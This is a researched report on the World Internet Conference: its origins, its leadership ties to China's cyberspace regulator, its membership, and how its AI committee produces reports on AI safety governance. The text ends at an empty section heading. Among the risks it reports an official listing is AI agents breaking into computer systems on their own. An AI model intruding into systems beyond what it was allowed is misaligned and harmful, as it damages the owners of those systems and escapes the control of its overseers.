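# The World Internet Conference: its leaders and its work on AI governance

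## How a summit in Wuzhen became an international organization

The World Internet Conference (WIC, 世界互联网大会) is a Beijing-based organization that holds meetings and publishes reports on how countries should develop and govern the internet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Until July 2022, the name referred only to an annual summit in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province, near Shanghai. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), started the summit in 2014 with the provincial government. The summit is still the organization's main event, and the latest one closed on 5 November 2026. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕* (刘, 吴 and 许, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, puts attendance at about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions.

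### The regulator and its first summit

The CAC's name was new in 2014. The agency had started as a department of the government's information office, without management staff of its own. By the time of the summit, according to the online magazine China-US Focus, it was as powerful as the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. It also handled the daily work of a new top-level cybersecurity group that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had set up. Its director, Lu Wei, had drawn both praise and anger at home for crackdowns on social media and online fraud. The summit was the international debut of both the agency and Lu.

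The summit was also a place to promote a position on how the internet should be governed. Its official theme was "An Interconnected World Shared and Governed by All", but the day before it opened, the news report *Amnesty feels 'chill' from China Internet meeting* (2014) carried a statement in which the rights group Amnesty International said China seemed eager to turn its domestic internet rules into a model for the world.

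The guests included representatives of foreign governments, Facebook, Cisco and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. Shortly before midnight one night, someone slipped a draft joint declaration under their hotel room doors. Among other things, it called for "respect for the cyber sovereignty of all nations", as David Bandurski recalls in China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022). It is still unknown who wrote it. The internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis calls the episode a "procedural fiasco" in Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China’s latest governance body*. Few of the guests signed when asked, some objected, and the organizers did not mention the text on the final day.

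The failure was partly procedural. The organizers wanted foreign signatories for their document, but the summit had guests rather than members, and the guests had no agreed way to amend a text or vote on it.

### Two ideas of who should decide

Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders. At Wuzhen in 2015, Xi asked other countries to respect each state's choice of how to develop and manage its internet. Bandurski objects that the principle gives rights to the state and so removes the basis for foreign criticism of censorship or surveillance. Countries that accepted it would in effect be approving everything the Chinese authorities now do to control information.

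The main alternative is the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with governments. A United Nations working group on internet governance used it in 2005. According to its own report (互联网管理工作组, 2005), the group's 40 members came from governments, business and civil society and took part as equals, each in a personal capacity. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that began in 2006, still works in much the same way. Governments hold 13 of the 40 seats on the panel that advises on its program, and the technical community, civil society and the private sector hold nine each (Internet Governance Forum, *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026*).

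Both camps use the phrase "on an equal footing", but they disagree about who should be equal. The World Internet Conference's *Fundamental Principles* (2019) states that all countries, whatever their size or wealth, may take part in making the rules of cyberspace on an equal footing. The Internet Governance Forum Support Association's articles of association apply the phrase to the stakeholders who attend the UN forum.

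The Chinese version appeals to governments that feel outnumbered by American companies and Western engineers, and the WIC's principles call for more representation of developing countries. The multistakeholder side also has a weak record. Komaitis, who favors it, concedes that the UN forum had produced few tangible policy results by 2022. He complains that civil society was "neither invited nor welcome" in Wuzhen.

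Amnesty asked companies to boycott the 2015 summit, but they came anyway, and in 2017 the chief executives of Apple and Google both attended. The organizers made exceptions to the controls they were defending. In 2015 they streamed Xi's speech on YouTube, which China blocks, and gave guests special passes to get around the Great Firewall, the filtering system that keeps foreign sites out.

### The conversion of 12 July 2022

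The summit became an organization after running a reduced online and in-person program during the pandemic. *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*, Li's report for the South China Morning Post, describes a ceremony in Beijing with a congratulatory letter from Xi and a speech by Huang Kunming, a member of the party's Politburo. Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, took the organization's top post.

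Six bodies initiated the new organization, and five of them are Chinese:

- The GSMA is the international trade association of mobile phone operators, with headquarters in London. It is the only foreign initiator.
- CNCERT, the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team, coordinates China's response to attacks on its networks. It is a state body.
- CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center, is also a state body. According to the World Economic Forum's *China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC)*, it manages the .cn domain, allocates IP addresses and surveys internet use. It runs the national domains under authorization from the industry ministry, as China Daily's *Internet domain name registration* (2019) explains.
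- Alibaba and Tencent are private companies, and two of the largest in Chinese technology.
- Zhejiang Lab, which the WIC's English pages also spell "Zhijiang Lab", is a research institute with the backing of the provincial government that co-hosts the summit.

No foreign government or foreign state agency is among the six, so the WIC's claim to be "international" at its founding depended on the GSMA and the members. Xinhua reported more than 100 members, both organizations and individuals, from nearly 20 countries. As Li noted, the WIC did not publish a list, so outsiders could not check how many were Chinese.

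Bandurski and Komaitis, both writing that summer, expected China to use the organization to advance its policies. Bandurski worried about foreign companies and experts lending their names to it. Komaitis doubted that it would get far, at least in the short term, because such organizations need a legitimacy that takes years to build and China itself still relied on ICANN and the UN forum. He was right at least that the new body would not soon displace the forum, which scheduled its 2026 annual meeting for December in Nairobi.

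### The organs and the missing charter

The World Internet Conference (2024) describes itself as having three main organs. The General Assembly is the supreme decision-making body and meets once every five years. The Council runs the organization between assemblies, and the Secretariat, under Secretary-General Ren Xianliang, does the daily work. The organization also has a High-level Advisory Committee of prominent internet figures, who join by invitation and have no stated decision-making power.

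The General Assembly meets every five years, so the Council makes the decisions in between. Zhuang chaired its eighth meeting on 6 November 2025, when it was still the "First Council". According to the World Internet Conference (2025), the Council adopted the annual work report at that meeting, created committees on e-commerce and on digitizing cultural heritage, confirmed new leaders for the AI committee and approved a list of new members. 中国网's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026) lists another Council meeting on the program of the November 2026 summit. 刘 and colleagues report that an annual report and a work plan for 2027 were also adopted at that summit. If the five years are counted from the founding, the next General Assembly is due in 2027.

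The WIC does not explain in its self-description how Council members get their seats, how many there are, whether the assembly elects the chair, or whether a senior member's vote counts for more than an ordinary member's. In most associations the assembly elects the council and the council picks the officers, and the WIC may well do the same. The WIC presumably has a charter, which would settle these questions, since an organization with graded membership and an assembly every five years needs written rules, but no public copy has been found.

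The same gap leaves the WIC's legal form uncertain. An "international organization" can be a body that states create by treaty, like the UN, or an association with members in several countries that is subject to the law of the country where it has its seat. The available evidence strongly suggests that the WIC is the second kind. Companies, a trade association and agencies initiated it, none of its membership categories is for states, and neither Li nor Bandurski mentions a treaty when describing its founding.

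An association normally states its legal basis at the start of its charter. The first article of the charter of the small body that supports the UN forum establishes it as a non-profit association under the Swiss Civil Code. Chinese associations do this too. The charter of the national accountants' institute, the 中国注册会计师协会 (2018), names the Ministry of Civil Affairs as its registrar and the Ministry of Finance as its supervising ministry, and provides for a Communist Party organization inside the institute. If the WIC is registered the same way, a ministry or agency supervises it, and the CAC would be the obvious candidate. But no registration record has been found either, so this is an inference from how other Chinese associations work.

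Bandurski went further in July 2022, two days after the founding. Based on the party's usual practice, he predicted that the CAC would run the Secretariat from inside its own offices, which would make the WIC "a limb" of the party's external propaganda system.

### Who belongs, and how they join

Membership has grown since June 2024, when the World Internet Conference (WIC, 2024) told prospective members that it had nearly 140 members from around 30 countries and regions. The latest available figure is 190 members from around 40 countries. It comes from the WIC's description of itself, in a version that mentions eleven Wuzhen summits and so dates from after November 2024. The Council has admitted more members since then, so the current number is probably higher. The WIC does not break down the 190 by type or country, so the Chinese share cannot be calculated.

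The WIC has six categories of membership, one of which is for the initiators. Influential organizations can apply to become members or senior members. Another category is for prominent individuals and selected graduates of the WIC's youth leadership program. Non-profit institutions must have existed for at least two years. The last category, cooperation members, is for small and medium-sized companies from developing countries other than China, which suggests the organization hopes to grow there. Applicants fill in a form online, and the Council approves the list of new members. The invitation doesn't mention a fee, so it is unknown what members pay, if anything. It offers them access to events, a role in specialized committees, publicity through the WIC's media channels and "government-enterprise exchange activities". These exchanges are probably a large part of the attraction for a foreign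 company with business in China.

Several such companies have joined or taken part. The American chipmaker AMD was among the new members the World Internet Conference (2024) introduced in December 2024. A July 2025 list from the World Internet Conference (2025) includes the British Standards Institution, Baidu, Ant Group and the state-owned carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Executives from Tesla, Qualcomm and Nokia spoke at a members' meeting in November 2022, according to the World Internet Conference's *WIC Member Representative Symposium held in Wuzhen* (2022). The web company of China's national state broadcaster joined in late 2024, according to the World Internet Conference (2024).

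A fairly full list exists only for the individual members. The World Internet Conference's *Individual Members*, which is undated, lists 33 people, about half of them foreign. They include Francis Gurry, a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency, and Eugene Kaspersky, who runs the Russian security company of that name. The engineers are more striking. Louis Pouzin of France, Jun Murai of Japan and Nii Quaynor of Ghana all helped build the internet in their countries or regions, and Paul Wilson is listed as head of the registry that hands out IP addresses across the Asia-Pacific. They belong to the technical community on which the multistakeholder model depends, and are respected in it.

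Foreign nationality is weak evidence of a member's independence, though. Another individual member, David Ferguson, is British, but according to the World Internet Conference (2025), he has worked since 2010 for Foreign Languages Press, a Chinese state publisher, and holds the Chinese government's Friendship Award. His membership therefore adds little outside perspective.

Komaitis's remark about civil society is now partly out of date. In December 2024 the World Internet Conference (2024) presented five new non-profit members, from Tanzania, Azerbaijan, Vietnam, Nepal and Ghana. They are a parliamentary network on internet governance, a youth union, an internet industry association, a research network and a foundation that trains young people in internet policy. None of them is a human rights group, and the parliamentary network lists "digital sovereignty" among its guiding principles.

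## The chair, the vice-chair and the secretary-general

The WIC describes its governing bodies but not its officers' duties, so the best evidence of what each office involves is what its holder does in public. The four named officers are Zhuang Rongwen, the chair; Francis Gurry, the vice-chair; Ren Xianliang, the secretary-general; and Liang Hao, the executive deputy secretary-general.

### The chair

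Zhuang has been chair since the organization was founded in July 2022. He chairs the Council and hosts the opening ceremony of the Wuzhen Summit. He still held the office on 3 November 2026, when Zhejiang Online reported his speech at the summit's main forum.

His work for the WIC is secondary to his main job, running the CAC. He is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department and director of the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. That office and the CAC are in practice one agency with a party name and a state name. He still held all three titles on 1 December 2026, when the CAC's website carried his article from Qiushi, the party's theory journal.

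Zhuang comes from Fujian and worked there until he moved to Beijing in 2010. Xi Jinping spent 17 years of his career in the same province. Zhuang joined the CAC as a deputy director in 2015 and became director in the summer of 2018. Cao (2018), in *New head for cyberspace watchdog*, notes that he already had the propaganda post by then. China-US Focus' *China Names New Internet Overseer* (2018) describes him as "seen as an associate of President Xi Jinping" and says the job carries censorship duties and great power over technology companies. His speaker biography for MWC Barcelona, the GSMA's annual trade show, says he has a doctorate in engineering.

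Much of Zhuang's speech on 3 November 2026 concerned AI. He called for open-source development, with benefits for the whole world. He also said digital and AI technology must be reliable and controllable, and asked for full respect for each country's cyber sovereignty. He credited the underlying ideas to Xi, who had spoken in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a separate event in Shanghai.

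He went into more detail in an article published the same week in the CAC's magazine, China Cyberspace. The dangers he lists include opaque algorithms, flawed data, manipulation, and AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. Quoting Xi, he writes that AI must always remain under human control. He wants countries to assess the risks together and to help developing countries protect themselves. He also accuses "individual countries", presumably the United States above all, of fragmenting AI governance by treating too much technology as a security matter.

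These positions are very general. Zhuang doesn't explain in the article how a developer would make a model controllable, or who would check. He also doesn't discuss whether some models might be too dangerous to release openly, a question on which his two main themes, openness and control, could easily conflict. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, one of the WIC's initiators, did raise this problem at the summit, saying, according to People's Daily, that the whole open-source community has to balance sharing with preventing risks.

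Writing for party members in Qiushi, Zhuang treats AI mainly as a problem of order online. AI has made content much cheaper to produce and spread, he writes, and regulators now have to deal with algorithms, large models and agents as well as information. He calls the party's leadership the fundamental guarantee of this work and repeats Xi's warning that the party cannot stay in power for long unless it masters the internet. This is consistent with what he said in Wuzhen, because countries that accept cyber sovereignty also accept that the party's control of the Chinese internet, and of the AI models on it, is China's own business.

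### The vice-chair

Gurry, an Australian lawyer, led the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, from 2008 to 2020. He is the only vice-chair on the World Internet Conference's list of individual members. The list leaves out companies and institutions, so their representatives may also be vice-chairs, but none has been identified.

Gurry was vice-chair by 9 July 2025, when he opened a workshop on responsible AI in Geneva, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). The latest confirmation that he held the post is from 22 July 2026. His public role consists mostly of speeches and interviews. He has encouraged the WIC's young leaders in Wuzhen and spoken on digital health in Xi'an. He also took part in a WIC session on the 2.6 billion people still offline, held at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #13 Bridging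 the Digital Divide Focus on the Global South* lists a UN under-secretary-general and Tripti Sinha of ICANN among the other speakers. It is unclear whether Gurry has much say in the WIC's decisions.

His views on AI reflect his career. At a WIC meeting in July 2025, he said the main policy question was, in some respects, how far to favor machine creation over human creation. He said a balance was necessary, but "we haven't found that yet" (World Internet Conference, 2025). In an April 2026 interview with the WIC, he worried that AI was moving so fast that it might leave many people and countries behind, and said he wanted more people to get the skills to take part (World Internet Conference, 2026).

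Gurry's speech in Xi'an, which the World Internet Conference (2026) summarized, was the most substantial. He said that AI was cutting the time and cost of medical research, but that it might not do much to reduce health inequality, partly because international rules lag behind the technology. He defended patents and trade secrets as necessary for innovation, but also advocated open models, open biomedical datasets and biobanks, and praised China's work on them. These views fit the WIC's program, though in this speech he talks about access and skills rather than sovereignty, which Zhuang talks about.

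### The secretary-general and his deputy

Ren runs the Secretariat and speaks for the organization more often than anyone else. He gave the closing press conference in Wuzhen on 5 November 2026, which Legal Daily covered. In November 2025, the World Internet Conference named him dean of the WIC Digital Academy, which trains officials and others, mainly from developing countries. The academy took a new Chinese name in April 2026 to reflect its work on AI.

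Ren is a former CAC official. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, lists him as a deputy director of the agency from 2013 and Zhuang as one from 2015, so the two men were once colleagues of the same rank. Ren was already involved in the summit then. In December 2015 he spoke at a forum in Wuzhen on internet cooperation with Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, and China's state broadcaster identified him as a CAC deputy director.

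By May 2018 Ren had left that post to head a new body, the China Federation of Internet Societies. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the federation's vice-chairs included Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and a vice-minister of propaganda, and the CAC supervised it. Bandurski (2018) reports in *Building the Party's Internet* that its stated purpose was to "promote the development of Party organizations in the industry". He saw the federation as a sign that the party was becoming more involved in private internet firms.

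The federation and the WIC both have well-known companies as members, including Alibaba and Tencent in some form, and a former CAC deputy director in charge. The federation shows that the CAC had already used a membership association to organize the industry, and that Ren had experience running one. The resemblance doesn't prove that the CAC also supervises the WIC.

Ren's speeches on AI cover more practical risks than Zhuang's. In Hefei on 11 June 2025, he named data security, algorithmic bias, privacy, intellectual property and misinformation, and asked internet companies to put ethics at the center of their work, according to the World Internet Conference. A few weeks earlier, at an AI event in Beijing held by the American network equipment maker Cisco, he said that algorithms, models and data should be more open. He also wanted small companies to have affordable AI services, and AI that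 was "safe, reliable, and controllable" (World Internet Conference, 2025).

Speaking to officials from more than 30 countries and regions that November, he warned that the digital divide could become an even wider gap in AI. His statements since then have been similar. Ren's November 2026 article, published in the same issue of the CAC's magazine as Zhuang's, mostly lists the WIC's events, prizes and reports. At the end of the summit he promised further work toward a consensus on AI governance, but the press reports don't mention any specific rule he wants countries to adopt.

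In Hefei, Ren also endorsed "multi-stakeholder governance", though this is probably not much of a concession to the multistakeholder side. In a December 2025 speech, he promised to uphold "true multilateralism" (World Internet Conference, 2025), a phrase Chinese officials use for cooperation between states. He has also called for respect for cyber sovereignty. He seems to want companies and experts to join the discussion while governments stay in charge.

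Liang's title, executive deputy secretary-general (常务副秘书长), usually goes to the most senior of several deputies. The other deputies' names could not be found, nor could much about Liang's earlier career or views on AI. At the main forum in November 2026, he presented a new WIC scheme to support research, events and publishing projects, called the "co-building plan" for a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", the Chinese government's phrase for its vision of internet governance. Liang explained who could apply and how the WIC would review applications, according to People's Daily.

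### The case for state direction

The World Internet Conference (WIC) writes in its description of itself that the platform, "starting in China, belongs to the internet community of the world". Bandurski, by contrast, predicted in 2022 that it would be an arm of the party's external propaganda. Because the WIC has no public charter, these views have to be judged by who leads the organization, whose ideas it promotes and who does its work.

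The strongest evidence is that Zhuang both chairs the WIC and runs the CAC, the regulator. The party gave him his main job and can remove him from it, and he could hardly let the WIC take a position against his own agency. Members may still have chosen him freely, as the most powerful person in Chinese internet policy. If his successor at the CAC also becomes chair of the WIC, the position is in effect a CAC post. Zhuang, who is 65, has held both positions for as long as the WIC has existed as an organization, so there has been no such handover yet.

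Zhuang writes about the WIC as a means of carrying out Chinese policy. His article in the CAC's magazine ends with a list of ways to put Xi's concept of a shared future in cyberspace into practice, including making full use of the WIC as a platform. He signed the article with only his party and state titles.

Ren (2024), in *Building Consensus and Fostering Innovation to Advance the Building of a Community*, is just as open about it. He says that Xi's congratulatory letter of 2022 provided a "strategic blueprint" for the organization's development and that the WIC provides "Chinese wisdom and solutions". He wants the WIC to link China with other countries and to be "a Chinese platform" on which they share in the internet's benefits and governance. The secretary-general of an independent organization would not usually say that the head of a government's ruling party had drawn up the organization's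 plans, even if it shared some of that government's aims.

The CAC also does some of the summit's work directly. According to the CAC, it was one of three hosts of the forum on data governance on 4 November 2026, where Wang Jingtao, a CAC deputy director, spoke. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under the CAC, produces the summit's annual "blue books" on the state of the internet. 网信中国's *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026), a notice from the CAC's social media account, calls the books an important research result of the WIC, but also says that the volume on China takes Xi's thought on building a cyber power as its "scientific guide".

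The WIC's New Year reception in Beijing on 29 December 2025 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. About 300 people attended, including diplomats and representatives of international organizations. The WIC's report names six of them: Zhuang, four CAC deputy directors (Niu Yibing, Wang Jingtao, Yang Jianwen and Li Changxi) and Ren, who presided. The first five worked for the CAC, and Ren used to. Officials go to many receptions, so attendance alone proves little, but the choice of names suggests whom the WIC considers its most important guests.

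Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang opened the summit in 2024, as WIPO's *Embracing a People-Centered and AI-for-Good Digital Future* records, and Premier Li Qiang spoke in 2026, according to People's Daily. Their presence is not strong evidence that the government controls the WIC, because governments everywhere send senior politicians to open large international meetings on their soil, including meetings they do not control. The choice of speaker in two other years suggests that the party treats the WIC partly as propaganda work, which in Chinese official usage includes explaining China's policies to foreigners. For 2025, WIPO's *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video* (2025) names Li Shulei, a Politburo member who heads the Central Propaganda Department and is therefore Zhuang's superior there. Huang Kunming, who spoke at the founding ceremony in 2022, had the same job at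 the time.

### What the foreign participants add

The best argument for the opposing view is the GSMA, a large association with its own interests that has stayed involved since the WIC's founding. The WIPO reports list the GSMA's chief executive, John Hoffman, among the speakers at the opening ceremonies of 2024 and 2025. In March 2026, the WIC's AI committee held a forum during the GSMA's Barcelona show, and the WIC's academy ran a course with the association in Shanghai that year.

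Through this cooperation, the WIC gets a respected foreign partner and a place at one of the industry's main events, and the GSMA gets good relations with the regulator of a huge market. The GSMA has some leverage, since its departure would embarrass the WIC, but using it could damage those relations. The Chinese initiators outnumber the GSMA five to one, and there is no public sign that it can block a decision.

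Gurry's position has similar limits. A former head of a UN agency would damage his reputation by defending something indefensible, so his presence may discourage the WIC from cruder propaganda. He can also bring in people who would not come for Zhuang. But a vice-chair ranks below the chair, and in his known activities Gurry acts as an ambassador for the organization. His praise for China's open data projects is useful to the WIC even if it is sincere and correct.

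Foreign membership has continued to grow. In his November 2026 article, Ren gave a total of more than 240 members from nearly 50 countries and regions, up from 190 in the WIC's earlier description of itself. Foreigners also take part in the AI work. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as one of the AI safety program's two leads. Such people have reputations and jobs outside China, and it would be wrong to assume that they write what the CAC tells them to. They can influence what a report says about a technical risk, but there is much less reason to think that they can influence who leads the WIC or what it stands for.

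A public disagreement would be better evidence of the WIC's independence than any number of foreign names. The WIC could, for example, criticize a Chinese internet regulation, publish a dissent by foreign members, or elect a chair from outside the Chinese government. No such case is known from its first four years. Until there is one, it makes sense to treat the WIC's official positions as at least compatible with Chinese government policy, and usually as an expression of it.

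## The AI committee and how it produces a report

Most of the WIC's research on AI comes from its Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI committee), which first met in Wuzhen on 20 November 2024. It was the organization's first permanent specialized body. Ren Xianliang presided, according to China Daily (2024), and the meeting adopted working rules and a list of candidates for the committee's offices. The rules do not appear to be public, and it is unclear who drew up the list.

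Almost all the information about the committee comes from the WIC's own notices, many of them on China Daily's website. The notices give many names and dates but rarely mention disagreements.

### The officers and the plenary

The founding meeting elected Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab as chief chair, the committee's highest office. Wang also started Alibaba Cloud, so he had ties to two of the WIC's initiators.

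Five co-chairs rank below the chief chair, and the same five people appear in the founding report and in China Daily's July 2025 list of office holders. Two work in Europe. Schahram Dustdar studies distributed computing at TU Wien in Vienna, and Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. Zhang Yaqin heads an institute for AI industry research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhou Hongyi founded the Chinese security company 360. The fifth, Zeng Yi, is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Hall and Zeng both served on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI.

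The committee began with 24 vice-chairs and had 27 on the July 2025 list. Most are executives of Chinese companies, including the three state-owned carriers. Cisco, AMD, SAP and Nokia each have a vice-chair, all from the companies' Chinese operations. Mohamed Ben Amor, the secretary-general of the Arab ICT Organization, seems to be the only vice-chair with a job outside China. The duties seem fairly light. Vice-chairs give talks and moderate sessions, as Cisco's Victor Hou did at a forum the conference held in Hong Kong in April (World Internet Conference, 2026).

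One of the vice-chairs, Lu Wei, is a vice chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China. He is not the Lu Wei who ran the CAC when the Wuzhen Summit began. A Chinese court sentenced the former CAC head to 14 years in prison for bribery in 2019.

The committee also has advisers, who numbered eight at its founding. They include Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua. Xue and Zeng both belong to the leadership of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI. The committee therefore has access to some of the scientists who represent China on AI safety elsewhere.

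The committee had over 170 ordinary members at the start and over 190 by November 2025. They are individual experts, counted separately from the WIC's own members, who were about as numerous for a while. The full committee meets once a year. China Daily (2025) reports that members endorsed new vice-chairs and program leads at the 2025 plenary on 6 November. A smaller meeting of the chairs approved the annual work report and a draft work plan for 2026.

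The plenary's appointments need confirmation by the WIC's Council, which approved the new leaders the same day, according to the WIC. The plenary's own vote may also have been a formality. The new vice-chairs came from 360, Ant Group, the media company TMTPost and the bed maker Keeson, and the July list already includes executives from all four. Unless the WIC updated that list later, the plenary endorsed people who were already serving.

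### Whether Zeng Yi has replaced Wang Jian

In November 2026, People's Daily called Zeng the committee's 主任委员, which normally means its chair. Guangming Online, another state news outlet, used the same title. People's Daily also quoted Wang but identified him only as an academician and the director of Zhejiang Lab. As recently as 20 March, the WIC had called Zeng a co-chair.

A difference in translation is a more likely explanation than a change of chair. The English report of the founding meeting has a "chief chairman" and several "other chairpersons", so the chief chair's Chinese title may contain an extra word for "chief", and 主任委员 alone may be the ordinary title of each co-chair. If so, Zeng's position has not changed. Zeng may instead have taken over between March and November, but no report of a vote or handover has turned up.

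Wang was probably still chief chair in November 2026, but the last clear confirmation is from the plenary a year earlier. The missing title is only weak evidence that he had left the post, since newspapers often give only a speaker's main job.

### The three programs

The committee does its research through three programs, which cover standards, safety and governance, and industry. The first two each have one Chinese and one foreign co-lead.

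Wei Kai and John Higgins lead the standards program. Wei directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Higgins used to run DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and now chairs the International Association for AI Governance. In a May 2026 lecture, summarized in the World Internet Conference's *AI Technology Trends and Inclusive Development* (2026), Higgins called for more coordination in setting standards but also stressed technological sovereignty.

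China Daily lists 28 WIC members in this program, including Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, AMD and the British Standards Institution. The program also has five invited experts and four observers, including the AI company SenseTime and the Shanghai testing business of Germany's TÜV SÜD. The program is for discussing standards, not setting them. At a symposium on 15 May 2026, over 30 participants compared company practices and heard from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank. A WIC official said the results would help prepare a session at the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit in July (World Internet Conference, 2026).

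Sun Maosong of Tsinghua University leads the industry program. In 2025 it held symposia on AI for science and AI for health, according to China Daily (2025). Sun is the only named lead, but he may have a co-lead. He reported on the program's work at the 2025 plenary, but that doesn't show that he leads it alone, because Zeng alone reported there for the safety program, which has two leads.

Zeng's partner in the safety program, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end or permanently damage human civilization. Zeng worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences when the program began and is now a professor at Renmin University. He also takes extreme risks seriously. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, he said there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and drive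 them extinct, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

In his interview with Guangming Online four months later, Zeng was more optimistic about solutions. He said research had shown that developers could make a model very safe without any real loss in its ability to solve problems, but the outlet's account doesn't identify the research. He also wanted governments to warn companies about hazards, and countries to tell each other about safety incidents so that the same accident would not happen elsewhere.

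The World Internet Conference lists 24 WIC members in the safety program:

- The technology companies include Alibaba, Tencent, Lenovo, ZTE, Kingsoft Cloud and Nokia's Chinese business, as well as the three state-owned carriers.
- The web companies of People's Daily and the state broadcaster are members, along with CAICT, CNNIC and several universities and associations.
- The few members from abroad are the Arab ICT Organization, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

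Twelve invited experts take part as individuals. They include Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Lab and Yang Yaodong, who runs a center for AI safety at Peking University, as well as academics from Germany and Brazil. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of large AI models, is the only observer.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are all absent, though a DeepSeek engineer spoke at the main forum of the 2026 summit. The WIC doesn't say whether it invited any of them. Their absence is a weakness for a program that reports on frontier AI. Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax know from experience how Chinese companies build and test large models, but for the leading American models the program has to rely mostly on what the developers and outside testers publish.

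### From outline to report in 2025

The program's 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang Zhengqi and colleagues, calls for a global system with the UN at its center. It came out less than five months after a seminar on its outline.

More than 20 experts attended the seminar in Beijing on 20 June 2025. Zeng presented his proposed structure, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and George Chen of the University of Hong Kong gave talks. The commenters came from Chinese, British and German universities, Tencent, Sina Weibo, WIPO and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, among others. They wanted a framework that could adapt as AI changed and that graded responses by level of risk, and they asked for closer links to the UN's development goals. WIC representatives promised to use the comments and said the drafting team would also do field studies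 and data analysis (China Daily).

The team had a full draft by 12 September, only eight weeks before the summit. That day, more than 30 experts discussed it in Beijing and online. According to China Daily (2025), they approved of its overview of the problem but wanted a deeper analysis of what existing international arrangements have in common and where they differ. They also asked for more specific and workable proposals and a better balance between foresight and feasibility. These were serious requests for a report meant to design institutions.

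The published report has an appendix of recommendations, which may be the drafters' response to the criticism. This can't be confirmed because neither the September draft nor the individual comments seem to be public. The notices attribute all criticism to "experts" in general, so they don't show whether the foreign and Chinese participants wanted different things.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the finished report in Wuzhen on 8 November. China Daily (2025) reports that by then experts had "unanimously acknowledged the integrity and constructiveness of the Report". This could mean the revisions satisfied the critics, or it could just be press-release language.

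In the opening pages of the report, Zeng and colleagues list a writing group of 14 people. Five, including Zeng, are from his group of research institutes in Beijing, seven are from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two are from the WIC. None is from a foreign institution. Ó hÉigeartaigh is named as a co-lead but is not in the writing group.

A much longer list names contributors from more than 40 institutions, including Hall, the philosopher Vincent Müller, and Liang Hao of the WIC's Secretariat. It combines the program's members and invited experts with people who "provided contents or comments", so being listed doesn't show how much someone contributed or whether they agree with the conclusions.

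### The 2026 report

The committee chose its next topic at the end of 2025, when its plans for 2026 included the risks of frontier AI and how to govern them jointly. Zeng presented an outline in Beijing on 20 March 2026, this time to more than 50 experts. His institute, Beijing-AISI, co-organized the event, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

The discussion was broader than in the previous year. It included people from the OECD, UNESCO and Smart Africa, an African organization for digital development, as well as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The advisers Gong and Xue gave talks, as did two vice-chairs from security companies, Zhang Yong of QiAnXin and Pan Jianfeng of 360. Ó hÉigeartaigh and a WIC representative gave closing remarks. The WIC also announced that it wanted to publish the report annually.

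The next known step was a seminar in Beijing on 15 July about the joint governance of frontier AI risks. The only available account is 金融界's *“前沿AI安全风险协同治理”研讨会在京召开提三点建议* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese financial news site, so its details need some caution. Ren spoke, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, sent a video message. The summary gives only one of the seminar's three suggestions, which is to get better at identifying and assessing risks.

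The summary doesn't mention a draft. The seminar's theme is nearly the same as the second half of the report's title, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Risk Understanding and Coordinated Governance*, and it was held when drafting should have been well under way. It probably served the same purpose as the September 2025 meeting, but this is a guess. Zeng presented the finished report at the Wuzhen Summit in early November, more than seven months after the seminar on the outline.

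### Who approves the text

It is unclear who had to approve either report before publication. The chairs met two days before the 2025 report came out, but the account of that meeting mentions only the work report and the work plan. The 2025 text may have been part of one of these, or the chairs may have dealt with it separately.

The Secretariat probably has final approval over the committee's reports. Two WIC employees helped write the 2025 report, and readers must send questions to the WIC's research address. After the September seminar, a WIC official announced that the team would revise the draft. The Council confirms the committee's leaders, so it could also ask to see a report, but there is no sign that it does.

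Ó hÉigeartaigh's authority over the text is just as uncertain. He commented on the 2025 report at both seminars and presented the finished version, so he had several chances to ask for changes. The committee's working rules would determine whether he could have blocked a passage he disagreed with or published a dissent.

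## What the AI reports and forums say, and what effect they have

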